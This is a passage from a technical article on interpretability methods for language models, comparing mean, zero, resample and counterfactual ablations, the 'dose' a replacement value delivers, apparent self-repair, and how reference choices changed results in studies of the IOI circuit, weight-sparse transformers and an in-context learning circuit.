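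| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 on the true statement, 1 on the false one | +1 | +1 |
| Partner's value | 1 on the true statement, 3 on the false one | −1 | −1 |
| Mean of a balanced task set | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| General-text mean | 0.2 | −1.8 | +1.8 |

The last two rows show a problem that an average over all prompts can hide. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero moves it past the partner's value, towards the verdict "false". On the false statement, setting it to zero also moves it towards "false", but that is the correct verdict, so an ablation meant to remove the neuron's signal doubles it. The general-text mean does almost the same in this example, because the neuron is nearly inactive on ordinary text.

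The balanced mean gets a dose of 0 because it contains equal numbers of true and false statements. More generally, let $q$ be the share of the reference set that belongs to the same class as the prompt. Suppose the activation averages $a(x)$ on these references and $a(x')$ on the others. The mean is then

$$\bar{a} = q\,a(x) + (1 - q)\,a(x')$$

The dose is a linear function of the replacement value, so the dose of this mixture is the same mixture of the two doses:

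$$\lambda(\bar{a}) = q(+1) + (1 - q)(-1) = 2q - 1$$

The dose is 0 when $q = 0.5$. If 80% of the references share the prompt's class, the dose is +0.6, and mean ablation leaves 60% of the signal in place. If all of them do, the dose is +1, and mean ablation leaves the signal unchanged.

These are averages over pairs, and a single pair's value can be far from them because the formula divides by that pair's own contrast. For example, if a pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4 and the reference mean is 2, the midpoint is 2.5 and the contrast is −0.2, so the mean has a dose of −5. The replacement value is ordinary for the neuron, but it is far from both activations relative to the small gap between them.

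With a balanced set of donors, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 and removes the signal on every prompt. Resampling also gives an average dose of 0, but individual doses need not be near 0. On about half of the prompts, the donor comes from the prompt's own class, which gives a dose near +1 and leaves the signal roughly unchanged. On the rest, the donor comes from the opposite class, which gives a dose near −1 and reverses the signal. If all the donors within a class were identical, these doses would have a variance of exactly 1. Averaged over many draws, the two methods give the same result only if the model's response is linear in the dose.

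### How later components respond to the dose

Ahmad and colleagues tested this response in four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They took true statements from an existing collection of facts and made a false version of each by substituting another answer of the same type. Each model judged every statement true or false, and they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. Their metric was the average logit of the right verdict's words minus that of the wrong verdict's words.

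In every model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that contribute much of the verdict. Setting the core to its partner values removed between 53% and 57% of the model's margin for the right verdict. They then calculated the doses that standard ablations of these neurons produce. The dose of mean ablation reached 5.1 in absolute value on some pairs. Under resampling, the variance of the dose was between 1.35 and 2.48, depending on the neuron, compared with 1 for a fair coin flip between +1 and −1.

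Next they set the core to a series of chosen doses and measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the verdict at each one. These parts were mostly single neurons, along with some fixed directions in the outputs of heads and MLP blocks, and the study refers to all of them as directions. The measurement has three steps:

1. Set the core to dose $\lambda$ and record the margin for the right verdict.
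2. Replace the later direction's value with the value it takes on the partner prompt, with the core at the same dose there.
3. Record how far the margin falls. This is the direction's contribution at that dose.

They found that the contribution follows a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what direction $r$ contributes when the core is neutral, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the core's signal. Directions with a positive slope are relays, which pass the signal on, and those with a negative slope are counterweights, which oppose it.

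Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues count these 68 as following the law, but their criterion tests only whether there is a slope, not whether each response is a straight line. The evidence for straightness comes from the contributions they measured at +0.5 and −0.5, after fitting lines at +1, 0 and −1. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these held-out doses, depending on the model, and the median error was 9% of a direction's full range.

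The responses bend slightly, since both a quadratic curve and interpolation between neighbouring measurements predicted the left-out doses more accurately than a single straight line. But adding a quadratic term changed the estimated slopes by less than their standard errors. A line is a good approximation for these directions between −1 and +1, and within that range the choice between a mean and an average over many donors should make little difference to their measured contributions.

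### Apparent self-repair

Ablating an important component often does less damage than its normal contribution would suggest, because later components compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are one example.

McGrath and colleagues found the same pattern in Chinchilla and named it the Hydra effect. They gave the model prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a person plays, ablated one attention layer at a time and measured what every other layer then contributed directly to the top token's logit. When they ablated layer 18 in their illustrative runs, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit, lowered it less. When they ablated middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

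A component that always cancels part of another's output can produce measurements similar to those of a backup that switches on when the other is removed. Suppose component A adds 10 to the right answer's logit, and a later component B always subtracts 70% of whatever A adds. In a normal run they contribute 3 between them. If an experimenter deletes A, B has nothing left to subtract, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10. B's contribution has risen from −7 to 0, so B seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, although it followed the same rule in both runs.

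Ahmad and colleagues argue that many reported cases of self-repair are of this kind. One counterweight neuron in Qwen has a slope of −1.16. It contributes about −1.8 when the core is neutral and, on its fitted line, about −3.0 in the clean model. Ablating the core with a dose of 0 therefore raises the neuron's contribution by about 1.2, which looks like compensation, but the contribution is still negative and counts against the right verdict.

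The linear law also shows how the replacement value affects the amount of apparent repair. Relative to the clean model, a direction's contribution changes by

$$E_r(\lambda) - E_r(+1) = \gamma_r(\lambda - 1)$$

For the Qwen neuron, a donor with a dose of +1 gives no change, a neutral mean gives a rise of about 1.2, and a donor with a dose of −1 gives a rise of about 2.3. The neuron and its rule are the same in all three cases, so two studies could report different amounts of self-repair just because one used means and the other used donors. Differences in dose may also explain some of the variation between donors that McGrath and colleagues observed, although nobody has measured their donors' doses.

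Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the account holds for a circuit they hadn't chosen themselves, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. They made pairs by exchanging the two names and set two Name Mover Heads in layer 9 to different doses. This could affect the ten heads of the published circuit that are in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the linear law, and all seven were counterweights. They included several of the backup heads, but the strongest was head 7 of layer 10, which suppresses copied tokens. Its slope was −0.89, about seven times the size of the next largest.

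Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third, head 10 of layer 11, responded nonlinearly. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that the core's signal was reaching it through head 7 of layer 10, and when they controlled that head as well, the response became nearly linear. This supports their account, although they added the control after seeing the nonlinear response.

Mean ablation of the two Name Movers had a median dose close to 0, as it should with a balanced reference set. But the dose fell outside −1 to +1 for 8% of pairs in one head and 40% in the other. The same procedure can therefore produce quite different doses in two heads with the same function in the same layer.

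Another proposed cause of self-repair is the final normalisation. Removing a large output can shrink the residual stream, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. In three of the instruction-tuned models, Ahmad and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most 4.5% of the changes in the counterweights they checked. But they had moved the core towards its partner's value instead of deleting it, and moving it doesn't necessarily shrink the stream. They say the calculation doesn't apply to deletions, where the effect is real and needs its own control.

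Some self-repair may also be genuine. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component could be inactive in the clean model and switch on only under ablation, and their results don't rule this out. The third module in the example from *Causal scrubbing* works this way. An experimenter has to measure the response at several doses to tell such a switch from a counterweight, because both explanations can fit the one point that a single ablation gives.

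The linear law is established only for doses between −1 and +1. Beyond −1, most responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 directions stayed linear. Many standard ablations fall outside the established range, including zero ablation in the worked example and mean ablation on pairs with a small contrast. The formula still gives their dose, but the linear law can't reliably predict their effect.

The main experiments also cover only one task, in which the model gives one of two verdicts in a single token. With more than two classes, the same replacement value can be a different dose for each component that reads it. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that differences in dose could also explain why automatic circuit searches find different circuits under different ablations.

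## Averages over general text and averages over task prompts

An average over enough inputs no longer pushes the model towards any one donor's answer. It still contains whatever the inputs have in common, which is much less for web text than for ABC prompts.

### Three averages of one activation

Take a component's activation $a_t(x)$ at token position $t$ of a prompt. Let $g$ be its average over every token of a large body of general text, $\tau$ its average over every token of a set of task prompts, and $\tau_t$ its average over position $t$ alone in those prompts. Then

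$$a_t(x) = g + (\tau - g) + (\tau_t - \tau) + (a_t(x) - \tau_t)$$

This is true of any activation, because the added terms cancel. Each bracket holds a different kind of information:

- $\tau - g$ is what the task prompts share throughout and ordinary text lacks, such as their topic or language.
- $\tau_t - \tau$ is what they share at this position, such as "a name comes next".
- $a_t(x) - \tau_t$ is what sets this prompt apart from the others, such as "Mary".

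Replacing the activation with $\tau_t$, the position-matched task mean, removes only the last bracket. The pooled task mean $\tau$ removes the last two, and the general-text mean $g$ removes all three. Zero ablation removes all three brackets and $g$. If the task depends on information that the ablation removed, the circuit has to recompute it from the prompt.

Suppose, as before, that a Name Mover Head writes 4 units of "a name comes next" at the final "to" and nowhere else in a 14-token prompt. The position-matched mean keeps all 4 units, while the pooled task mean keeps 4/14, or about 0.3. If a name comes next after one in a hundred tokens of web text, the general-text mean keeps 0.04.

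An experimenter can also average activations over general text separately at each position, for example over the tenth token of many documents. The tenth token of an unselected passage can be almost anything, so this average adds little to a pooled average except information about the position itself. In the X-Proportion model, a separate average for each position would preserve the position vector that the head depends on, while a pooled average would blend the vectors for all positions.

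### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used averages over general text to find circuits in weight-sparse transformers, which are models with most of their weights fixed at zero so that each neuron connects to few others. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models were trained on Python code written by other OpenAI models, with 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to the full range of the language.

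They devised 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, a search algorithm learns which nodes to keep and freezes the rest at their averages over the training distribution. The algorithm looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. Each node is either kept at every token position or frozen at every position, and, judging by the description, a frozen node has the same value at all positions.

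These averages still carry the information that the text is code. They carry almost no information about whether a string is open at this point or what a variable is named, because each such detail is true of only a small part of the training data.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early MLP neuron responds to opening marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

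Only the second neuron distinguishes the two versions of the prompt. If the opening quotation mark were always at the same position, the first neuron would have nearly the same activation there in every prompt. A position-matched mean over task prompts would then supply this activation, and the search could leave the neuron out. The mean over Python is a poor substitute for it, because most tokens aren't opening quotation marks. This comparison is a prediction based on the neurons' different roles, since the circuit was found using only the general-text mean.

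The same attention head has a query, the vector that helps determine which tokens the head attends to, that seems to be constant but not zero. Setting the query to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 per token across the training distribution, while holding it at a constant value raised the loss by only 0.000026, avoiding about 82% of that increase. A mean over general text preserves this kind of constant offset.

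Another task tests whether the model remembers a variable's type. The code sets the variable `current` to either an empty set or an empty string, and later the model has to continue the name with `.add` or `+=`. Gao and colleagues believe that the circuit works in two steps:

1. One attention head copies the name `current` onto the token that shows the type.
2. When the name comes up again, a second head finds the token carrying that name and copies the type from it.

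In this version of the task, the variable always has the same name, so a position-matched task mean would already contain the result of the first step, and the circuit would need only the second. An average over all Python code blends the names of many variables, so the circuit has to include both steps.

Gao and colleagues also have a version in which the two prompts in a pair share a name, but different pairs have different names. Patching from a prompt's counterfactual partner then supplies the name, so the copying step drops out of the circuit. In early experiments, they found that patching between partners made good scores easier to get but gave circuits that were "qualitatively unsatisfying". A task mean over this version would blend the names, so the circuit would have to keep the copying step.

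A circuit that includes the parts that read the context can help predict what the model will do in a different context. Gao and colleagues found that, when closing nested lists, the model measures nesting depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over the earlier tokens. A very long list should dilute this average, and the unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This supports their account of the circuit, but it doesn't show that a task mean would have missed the mechanism.

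Even with a general-text mean, these circuits don't rebuild all of the context. The models add scores to their logits from a table that depends only on the latest token. The search doesn't ablate this table, so the circuit gets information about what usually follows that token without having to compute it. After pruning, Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the logits because pruned models are often badly calibrated, and they say it's unclear whether this is principled.

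The results may not carry over directly to ordinary transformers either. The models tested keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each location and set the rest to zero. Many nodes therefore probably have averages close to zero, which would make ablating to the general-text mean more like zero ablation than it would be in an ordinary transformer.

### One head across web text

McDougall and colleagues wanted to explain what head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small does across the whole training distribution. They define mean ablation only as using the mean "over some distribution", but their main experiments use OpenWebText, so they probably took the mean over that dataset too.

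They call the head's main role copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". To find out how much of the head's effect this explains, they deleted everything else the head does:

1. They split the head's output into the contributions from each earlier token it attends to.
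2. They kept the contributions from the 5% of those tokens that the model was most strongly predicting as the next token, and replaced the others with their means.
3. From each contribution they had kept, they took only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from.
4. They measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

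They then compared this shift with the shift from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect on the output:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{partial}}}{D_{\text{full}}}$$

Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the effect. The reference distribution affects this score in two ways, through the means in step 2 and through $D_{\text{full}}$. If another reference distribution doubled $D_{\text{full}}$ and left $D_{\text{partial}}$ unchanged, the score would rise to about 88%, although the explanation would be no better.

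The score also depends on the metric. It was 45% when measured by the absolute change in the model's loss instead of KL divergence. This head had the highest score of any head in the last three layers, but many of the others scored above 50% when McDougall and colleagues applied only one half of the procedure. A high score on one half is therefore weak evidence for copy suppression.

General text is still the right reference for a claim about everything the head does. An ABC mean would preserve whatever the head does on every ABC sentence, such as lowering the logits of names in general, so the measured effect would not include it.

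For a narrower claim about IOI, McDougall and colleagues switched to ABC prompts. They replaced the input this head receives from the Name Mover Heads with a value from an ABC prompt. The head then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference of 0.08. This reference keeps the sentence structure but removes the Name Movers' choice of name, so it isolates the effect of that choice on the head's attention.

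### The IOI protocol

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit with position-matched task means. The procedure was:

1. Take one of the 15 templates and make ABC prompts from it, about seven according to Miller and colleagues.
2. Run GPT-2 Small on these prompts and record the output of every attention head at every token position.
3. Average each head's output separately at each position, using only prompts from this template.
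4. Run the model on an IOI prompt from the same template. Wherever a head at a given position is outside the circuit, overwrite its output with the matching average.
5. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and record the logit difference between the two names.

Each node in the circuit is a pair of a head and a position. A Name Mover Head, for example, keeps its own output at the final "to", but the average replaces its output at every other position. The circuit contains only 1.1% of these pairs, so the averages supply nearly all of the attention output in the test.

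Step 3 matters because the same position can hold different parts of speech in different templates. Compare these two prompts:

- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- "After lunch, John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to"

If we count the comma as a token, position 14 is the final "to" in the first prompt, where a name comes next, and "gave" in the second, where a name is much less likely. Averaging the two would leave the invented Name Mover Head with about 2 units of "a name comes next" instead of 4. The circuit would lose some information that Wang and colleagues meant it to have, and its score could fall for reasons unrelated to how the model chooses between names.

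### Prompts of different lengths

Position matching works best when prompts come from fixed templates. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a study of how language models do arithmetic, computes means over a large set of number pairs that don't appear in the test. It averages activations at each token position and aligns the test prompts in the same way, so an ablated neuron gets its mean value from a comparable position in other sums.

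When only one position matters, an experimenter can match it across prompts by its role rather than its index. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which the examples in a prompt teach the model to add one to every sum. Its mean ablation averages attention head outputs at the final "=" over 100 ordinary addition prompts. This averaging would still work if the prompts differed in length.

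A full set of position means is harder to construct for natural questions. Li and Subramani included two benchmarks of science questions, which vary in length. At each position, they average over the altered task prompts long enough to reach it. Beyond the end of the longest prompt, they use an average over all positions. The tokens averaged at a position may have different roles, since token 60 might be in the middle of one question and among the answer options of another. Late positions also have fewer prompts to average over. The study's main conclusions were the same under these means as under zero ablation, so they don't seem to depend on close matching.

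Position matching is impossible in free-form writing, because the thirtieth word of one story has no counterpart in another. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for components that contribute to creative writing in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They averaged each component's output over all the tokens of a reference set and used that average at every position, in both the prompt and the generated text. Some ablations of the same components raised the models' accuracy on factual questions.

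This average can't closely match both stories and factual questions. Some of the change in accuracy may therefore come from losing information that all the questions share, such as how long an answer should be. Glazer and colleagues found negligible changes in response length, so the loss of length information is an unlikely explanation. They also ablated 200 random components for comparison, which controls for the general effect of ablation but not for a component that specialises in the format of questions.

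### How many prompts to average

Close matching divides the reference prompts into small groups. With about 100 ABC prompts and 15 templates, each template has only about seven prompts, and an average over seven has $1/\sqrt{7}$, or 38%, of the spread of single donors. A general-text mean is rarely this noisy, because it can average over millions of tokens.

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rises steadily with the number of reference prompts in the ABC set, so the same heads would have scored above the published 87% with a larger set.

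The approximation for the gap between mean and resample ablation predicts a rise like this. Averaging over $n$ donors divides their variance by $n$, so the expected score is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, \bar{y}_n)] \approx f(x, \mu) + \frac{f''(\mu)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}{2n}$$

where $\bar{y}_n$ is the average over $n$ donors. Single donors give the IOI circuit a lower score than means do, so the last term must be negative if the approximation holds. It shrinks to a quarter of its size with four prompts and a hundredth with 100, which means that most of the rise should come early.

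We can roughly check the formula against the two ABC scores from *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 0.956 with means and 0.644 with single donors. If we treat 0.956 as the score for a very large set, the formula gives about 0.88 for four prompts and 0.91 for seven. Miller and colleagues needed about four prompts to reproduce the published 87%, which is close to the formula's 0.88. The agreement could be luck, because the studies differ in other ways and single donors may be too far from the average for the approximation to be accurate.

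It's less clear how the leftover variation lowers the score. Averaging over a small ABC set leaves some support for names such as "Gary", but the score is the difference between "Mary" and "John", so the effect is probably indirect. For example, the leftover signals might change where later heads attend.

### Features that every task prompt shares

The choice of mean also affects what a circuit contains when its nodes are learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, searched for circuits of such features by learning which ones to mask.

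Researchers who work with these features say that averaging over task prompts lets a circuit leave out features that are active throughout the task. In a coding task, for example, a feature for "this is Python" is active on every prompt. Replacing it with its mean over those prompts leaves it active, so the circuit doesn't have to include it. Under zero ablation, the circuit would need every feature that any part of the task depends on, including features that are active in all tasks. Most of these are of little interest to someone studying one task.

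A general-text mean falls between the two. It would supply features that are active on nearly all text, but very little of the Python feature, which is inactive on most of a general language model's training text. In a weight-sparse transformer trained only on Python, a mean over the pretraining distribution would supply the Python feature as well. Pretraining means can therefore give a circuit different information in different models.

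A smaller circuit under a task mean also explains less. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports near-perfect faithfulness with about 200 MLP neurons on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". Its formulas use the same symbol for the dataset used to compute the means and the dataset of test prompts, so the means are presumably over task prompts. If so, the 200 neurons are enough to choose between singular and plural when the mean activations of the other neurons already supply the information that a verb comes next.

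The logit difference would partly hide this dependence, as it does for names in IOI. Using general-text means instead of task means might change the score only slightly, even if the model became much less likely to produce a verb.

### Predictions for a direct comparison

No published study appears to have scored one circuit with both kinds of mean while keeping everything else the same. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* made a related comparison by ablating the heads behind off-by-one addition with zeros, with the mean over ordinary addition prompts, and with values specific to each prompt. With all three methods, the model always gave the ordinary sum instead of the off-by-one answer.

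The split explains why the choice made no difference there. Neither zeros nor ordinary addition prompts contain the signal to add one, so ablating with either removes it. But because the accuracies were 0% and 100%, we can't tell whether one method had a stronger effect than another. The comparison also didn't include a general-text mean.

For the IOI circuit, the split leads to three predictions:

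- The probability of "Mary" should be lower with a general-text mean than with an ABC mean, because the ablated heads no longer supply "a name comes next". The logit difference may change less. The MLP blocks, which the original test leaves intact, may also restore some of the missing information.
- A search with a general-text mean should find a larger circuit, since the circuit has to include components that recognise the sentence structure.
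- A circuit that works with a general-text mean should usually work with an ABC mean too, because it receives more information. The reverse should fail more often.

The last prediction may not always hold, because additional information can interfere with a circuit as well as help it. General-text values can also be disruptive, as the worked example of doses showed. A low score could therefore mean that the circuit lacks necessary components, or that the replacement values have disrupted the ones it has. To check, an experimenter could add back the components that recognise the sentence structure and see whether the score recovers.

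The table sets out which kind of mean fits which claim.

| Claim | Mean that fits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| These heads choose "Mary" over "John" once a name is due | Position-matched ABC mean | It keeps the sentence structure and removes the choice of name |
| These components also work out that a name is due | General-text mean | It removes most of that information from everything outside the circuit |
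| This head mainly suppresses copied tokens | General-text mean | The claim is about all text, so the reference should be too |
| This component does nothing that the task needs | Neither on its own | Both keep the component's usual offset and remove only its variation |

The claim in the last row calls for the stricter test from causal scrubbing, which uses single donors from the training distribution. Gao and colleagues found in early experiments that this test was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation loses little by comparison, because an unusual average matters only if the circuit depends on a supposedly irrelevant node, in which case the average should harm performance much more often than it helps.

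That argument is stronger for a circuit chosen in advance than for one found by search. A search that rewards good performance can leave a node frozen at its average because that value happens to help with the task. Testing the finished circuit with single donors from the training distribution would reveal some of these cases, because the node would no longer take the helpful value on every run.

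## Counterfactual pairs and badly chosen partners

A counterfactual pair uses a single donor input, rather than a mean over many inputs as in the previous section. The experimenter picks the donor to match the prompt in everything except the detail under study.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to study subject-verb agreement. One prompt is "The curtains near the scaffold", which should continue with "are". Its partner is "The curtain near the scaffold", which should continue with "is". The prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in only one of them. The ablation therefore changes only the part of a component's activation that depends on that token.

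A random donor of the same format might be "The letters near the window", which changes both nouns but keeps the subject plural. Such accidental similarities tend to average out over many donors because each draw changes different details. They don't average out when a fixed rule assigns the partners, because a flaw in the rule can bias the results for every prompt in the same direction.

Early patching experiments often added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's important tokens instead of replacing the tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods and found that they could identify different components as important. They recommended replacing tokens, because noisy embeddings don't correspond to any real text and can put the model into states it never encountered in training.

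### What the partner holds constant

The table lists four possible partners for "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The last three columns follow from the sentences themselves.

| Partner | Its answer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John | Which name is repeated | The order of the names in the first clause |
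| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John | Which name has which role | The first name is the repeated one |
| "When John and Alice went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Alice | Who the indirect object is | John is the repeated name |
| "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to" | No single answer | All the names, and whether one is repeated | The sentence structure |

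The first two partners both reverse the roles of John and Mary, but they don't test the same components. Suppose a head records only that the first person named is repeated. Its activation changes with the first partner, where the second person named is repeated, but not with the second partner. The head could look important in one experiment and irrelevant in the other.

The partner prompt with Alice uses the kind of random name that Mueller and colleagues warn about. Both prompts repeat John, so the heads that detect the repetition have nearly the same activations in each. Patching these heads has little effect, even though the model needs them to rule out John. The experiment therefore mostly tests how the model copies "Mary" instead of "Alice".

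The metric has to match the partner. If the partner's answer is "Alice", the natural metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "Alice". Subtracting the logit of "John" instead would measure something else. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark likewise compares the prompt's correct answer with the partner's. If both prompts have the same answer, this difference is always zero, so such pairs need another metric.

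Multiple-choice questions require a similar choice of partner. One of the benchmark's questions states that a box is brown, asks for its colour and lists "brown" as option D, on the last line. A partner that reorders the options moves the right answer to another line, while one that changes only the letters keeps it on the last line but gives it a new symbol. A component that tracks the line of the right answer should matter only in the first case.

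### Two partners for the same heads

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026), who weren't part of the weight-sparse study, measured how much the partner matters. Their prompts list example sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label. "Foo" might follow every pleasant sentence and "bar" every unpleasant one. The prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model must supply the label. They score the model by its margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (natural-log units). Each extra nat multiplies the odds of the right label over the wrong one by about 2.7.

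An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position to decide where to attend, and then copies a value from there. Gao and Gao propose that, for later heads, each label token's key encodes the class of the sentence before it, such as "pleasant", and its value encodes the label itself.

They tested this with two kinds of partner. One swaps "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. The other keeps the labels but replaces one example sentence with one of the opposite class. The table shows how the margin changed when they patched only the keys or only the values that eight heads in Qwen3-4B read at the label tokens.

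| Partner | Patch the keys | Patch the values |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence changed to the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The two rows come from different prompt sets, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the pattern clearly reverses. An experimenter who used only the first partner might conclude that the keys of these heads contribute nothing to the right answer.

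Replacing a sentence changes its words as well as its class, so Gao and Gao used a third partner as a control, with a different sentence of the same class and token length. The margin changed by only 0.08 nats, and no single patch from this partner moved it by more than 0.06. The effect in the second row therefore comes from the class, not the particular words.

Closely matched pairs can also produce impressive results that follow from the transformer architecture alone. When Gao and Gao patched the keys and values of the label tokens at every layer, they reproduced the full effect of exchanging the labels, −7.18 nats. This patch must reproduce the full effect in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens, and information about those tokens reaches other positions only through their keys and values. If the keys and values all come from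 the partner, every other position computes exactly what it would on the partner. Only patches at some of the layers, or of keys or values alone, can reveal anything about the model.

### A donor from the next row

Gao and Gao also tested whether the heads they had identified were enough to produce the answer. They ran the model normally up to the final arrow, where they kept the outputs of 79 heads and overwrote the outputs of all the others. The test covers only how the model retrieves the answer, because the label tokens have already stored their information by then.

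Gao and Gao first tried means over natural text. With these, the 79 heads, or an earlier version of the set, did no better than a random set of the same size or no heads at all. They attribute this to the means being so far from the heads' usual outputs that the later layers stopped working properly. This comes close to the missing comparison of general-text and task-matched means, but natural-text means don't reveal much about the circuit if no set of heads does better than an empty one.

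They then switched to references from the task, but made a mistake that they describe in an appendix. Their datasets stored each prompt in several consecutive rows, one for each set of labels. They took the donor for resampling from the next row and computed the mean for mean ablation across all the label sets.

In one dataset, some prompts used meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". The row after such a prompt contained the same sentences with the labels swapped, so that "food" followed the sentences about animals. In another dataset, all the labels were invented words, and the next row contained the same sentences and classes with a different pair of labels.

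| Donor | Sentences | Donor's correct answer | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next row, meaningful labels | Same as the prompt's | Always the prompt's wrong answer | Pushes towards the wrong answer |
| Next row, invented labels | Same as the prompt's | A label from the other pair, for the same class | Preserves information about the class |
| Corrected donor | Different | Either of the prompt's two labels, about equally often | None on average |

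The first donor would have given a head that writes the answer's label a dose of −1 on every prompt, when a neutral set of donors should average 0. Exchanged labels had been a good partner for finding where the model stores the labels, but they were a bad choice here because the experiment was supposed to remove the other heads' evidence, not reverse it.

The second donor had the opposite problem. A head that identifies the topic of the final sentence would have had nearly the same output on the donor as on the prompt, so the ablation left most of the output it was supposed to remove.

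In the corrected version, Gao and Gao's donor was the next prompt with the same label set, and they took means only over prompts with that label set. On the invented labels "foo" and "bar", the result for Qwen's 79 heads fell from +0.49 to −0.28. The new figure is the change from the whole model's margin of 0.55, so the corrected donor gives the circuit a margin of 0.27, about half the whole model's. The old figure appears to be measured the same way, in which case the faulty donor gave the circuit a margin of 1.04, almost twice the whole model's.

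The circuit still passes a weaker test, which is to do better than a random set of heads. Under the corrected donor, keeping the chosen heads lost 0.28 nats, compared with 0.65 for a random set of about the same size and 0.69 for keeping no heads. The chosen heads carry much of the answer, but they are not enough to reproduce the model's behaviour.

Correcting the donors that had the same mapping raised the scores of SmolLM3 and Llama. Gao and Gao write that such a donor can only help, but then the correction should have lowered the score in every model. Some of the overwritten heads normally work against the right answer, so preserving their information might have held the margin down in those two models, though nobody has tested this.

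The correction also reversed a conclusion about meaningful labels. With such labels, the model can follow the examples in the prompt or the ordinary meaning of the words. To separate the two, Gao and Gao ran each prompt once with the natural labels and once with the labels exchanged. In Qwen, the margins for the label that fits the examples were 5.40 and 0.35. Word meaning helps in the first case and hurts in the second, so it cancels from the average:

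$$R = \frac{5.40 + 0.35}{2} \approx 2.9, \qquad P = \frac{5.40 - 0.35}{2} \approx 2.5$$

$R$ is the part of the margin that follows the examples, and $P$ is the part that follows word meaning. The reversed conclusion was about whether SmolLM3's original set of heads carries $R$. With the matched reference, keeping only those heads lost 1.50 of 2.67 nats, so they carry less than half of $R$.

### Why single donors cost more with meaningful labels

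Even with correct donors, resampling left the margin on natural labels 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower than mean ablation did. On "foo" and "bar", the two methods gave nearly the same result for the 79 heads in Qwen, a loss of 0.28 nats with resampling and 0.22 with mean ablation.

Gao and Gao attribute this to the number of heads that can produce each kind of label. Many heads can weakly promote a familiar word like "animal", but only a few heads that copy any token can promote "foo". When they ablated heads one at a time on the natural labels, the effects of heads outside the circuit added up to −10 nats, compared with −3 for those inside. A donor's values in these outside heads therefore contain a lot of evidence for the donor's own label, which is wrong about half the time.

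That explains why the donor has a large effect, but not why the effect is negative on average. If donors support the right label as often as the wrong one, their direct contributions to the margin should cancel, so the extra loss has to come from a nonlinear step.

The final normalisation is one candidate. Let $c$ be the circuit's contribution before normalisation, $d$ the size of the donor's push and $\rho$ the factor by which the normalisation divides. Averaged over donors that push each way equally often, the margin is

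$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c + d}{\rho} + \frac{c - d}{\rho}\right) = \frac{c}{\rho}$$

The push cancels, but it also enlarges the residual stream, which increases $\rho$. If $c$ is 3 and the push raises $\rho$ from 1 to 1.25, the average margin falls from 3 to 2.4. The push would be strongest when many heads share one donor, as they did here. Later heads and MLP blocks could have a similar effect, and Gao and Gao's results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

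They later added 110 heads that matter for natural labels, which should have removed much of the donor's influence, but resample and mean ablation still disagreed in Qwen. The part of the margin that follows the examples was 0.16 nats below the whole model's with resample ablation and 0.97 nats above it with mean ablation.

### Donors in a sequence-copying task

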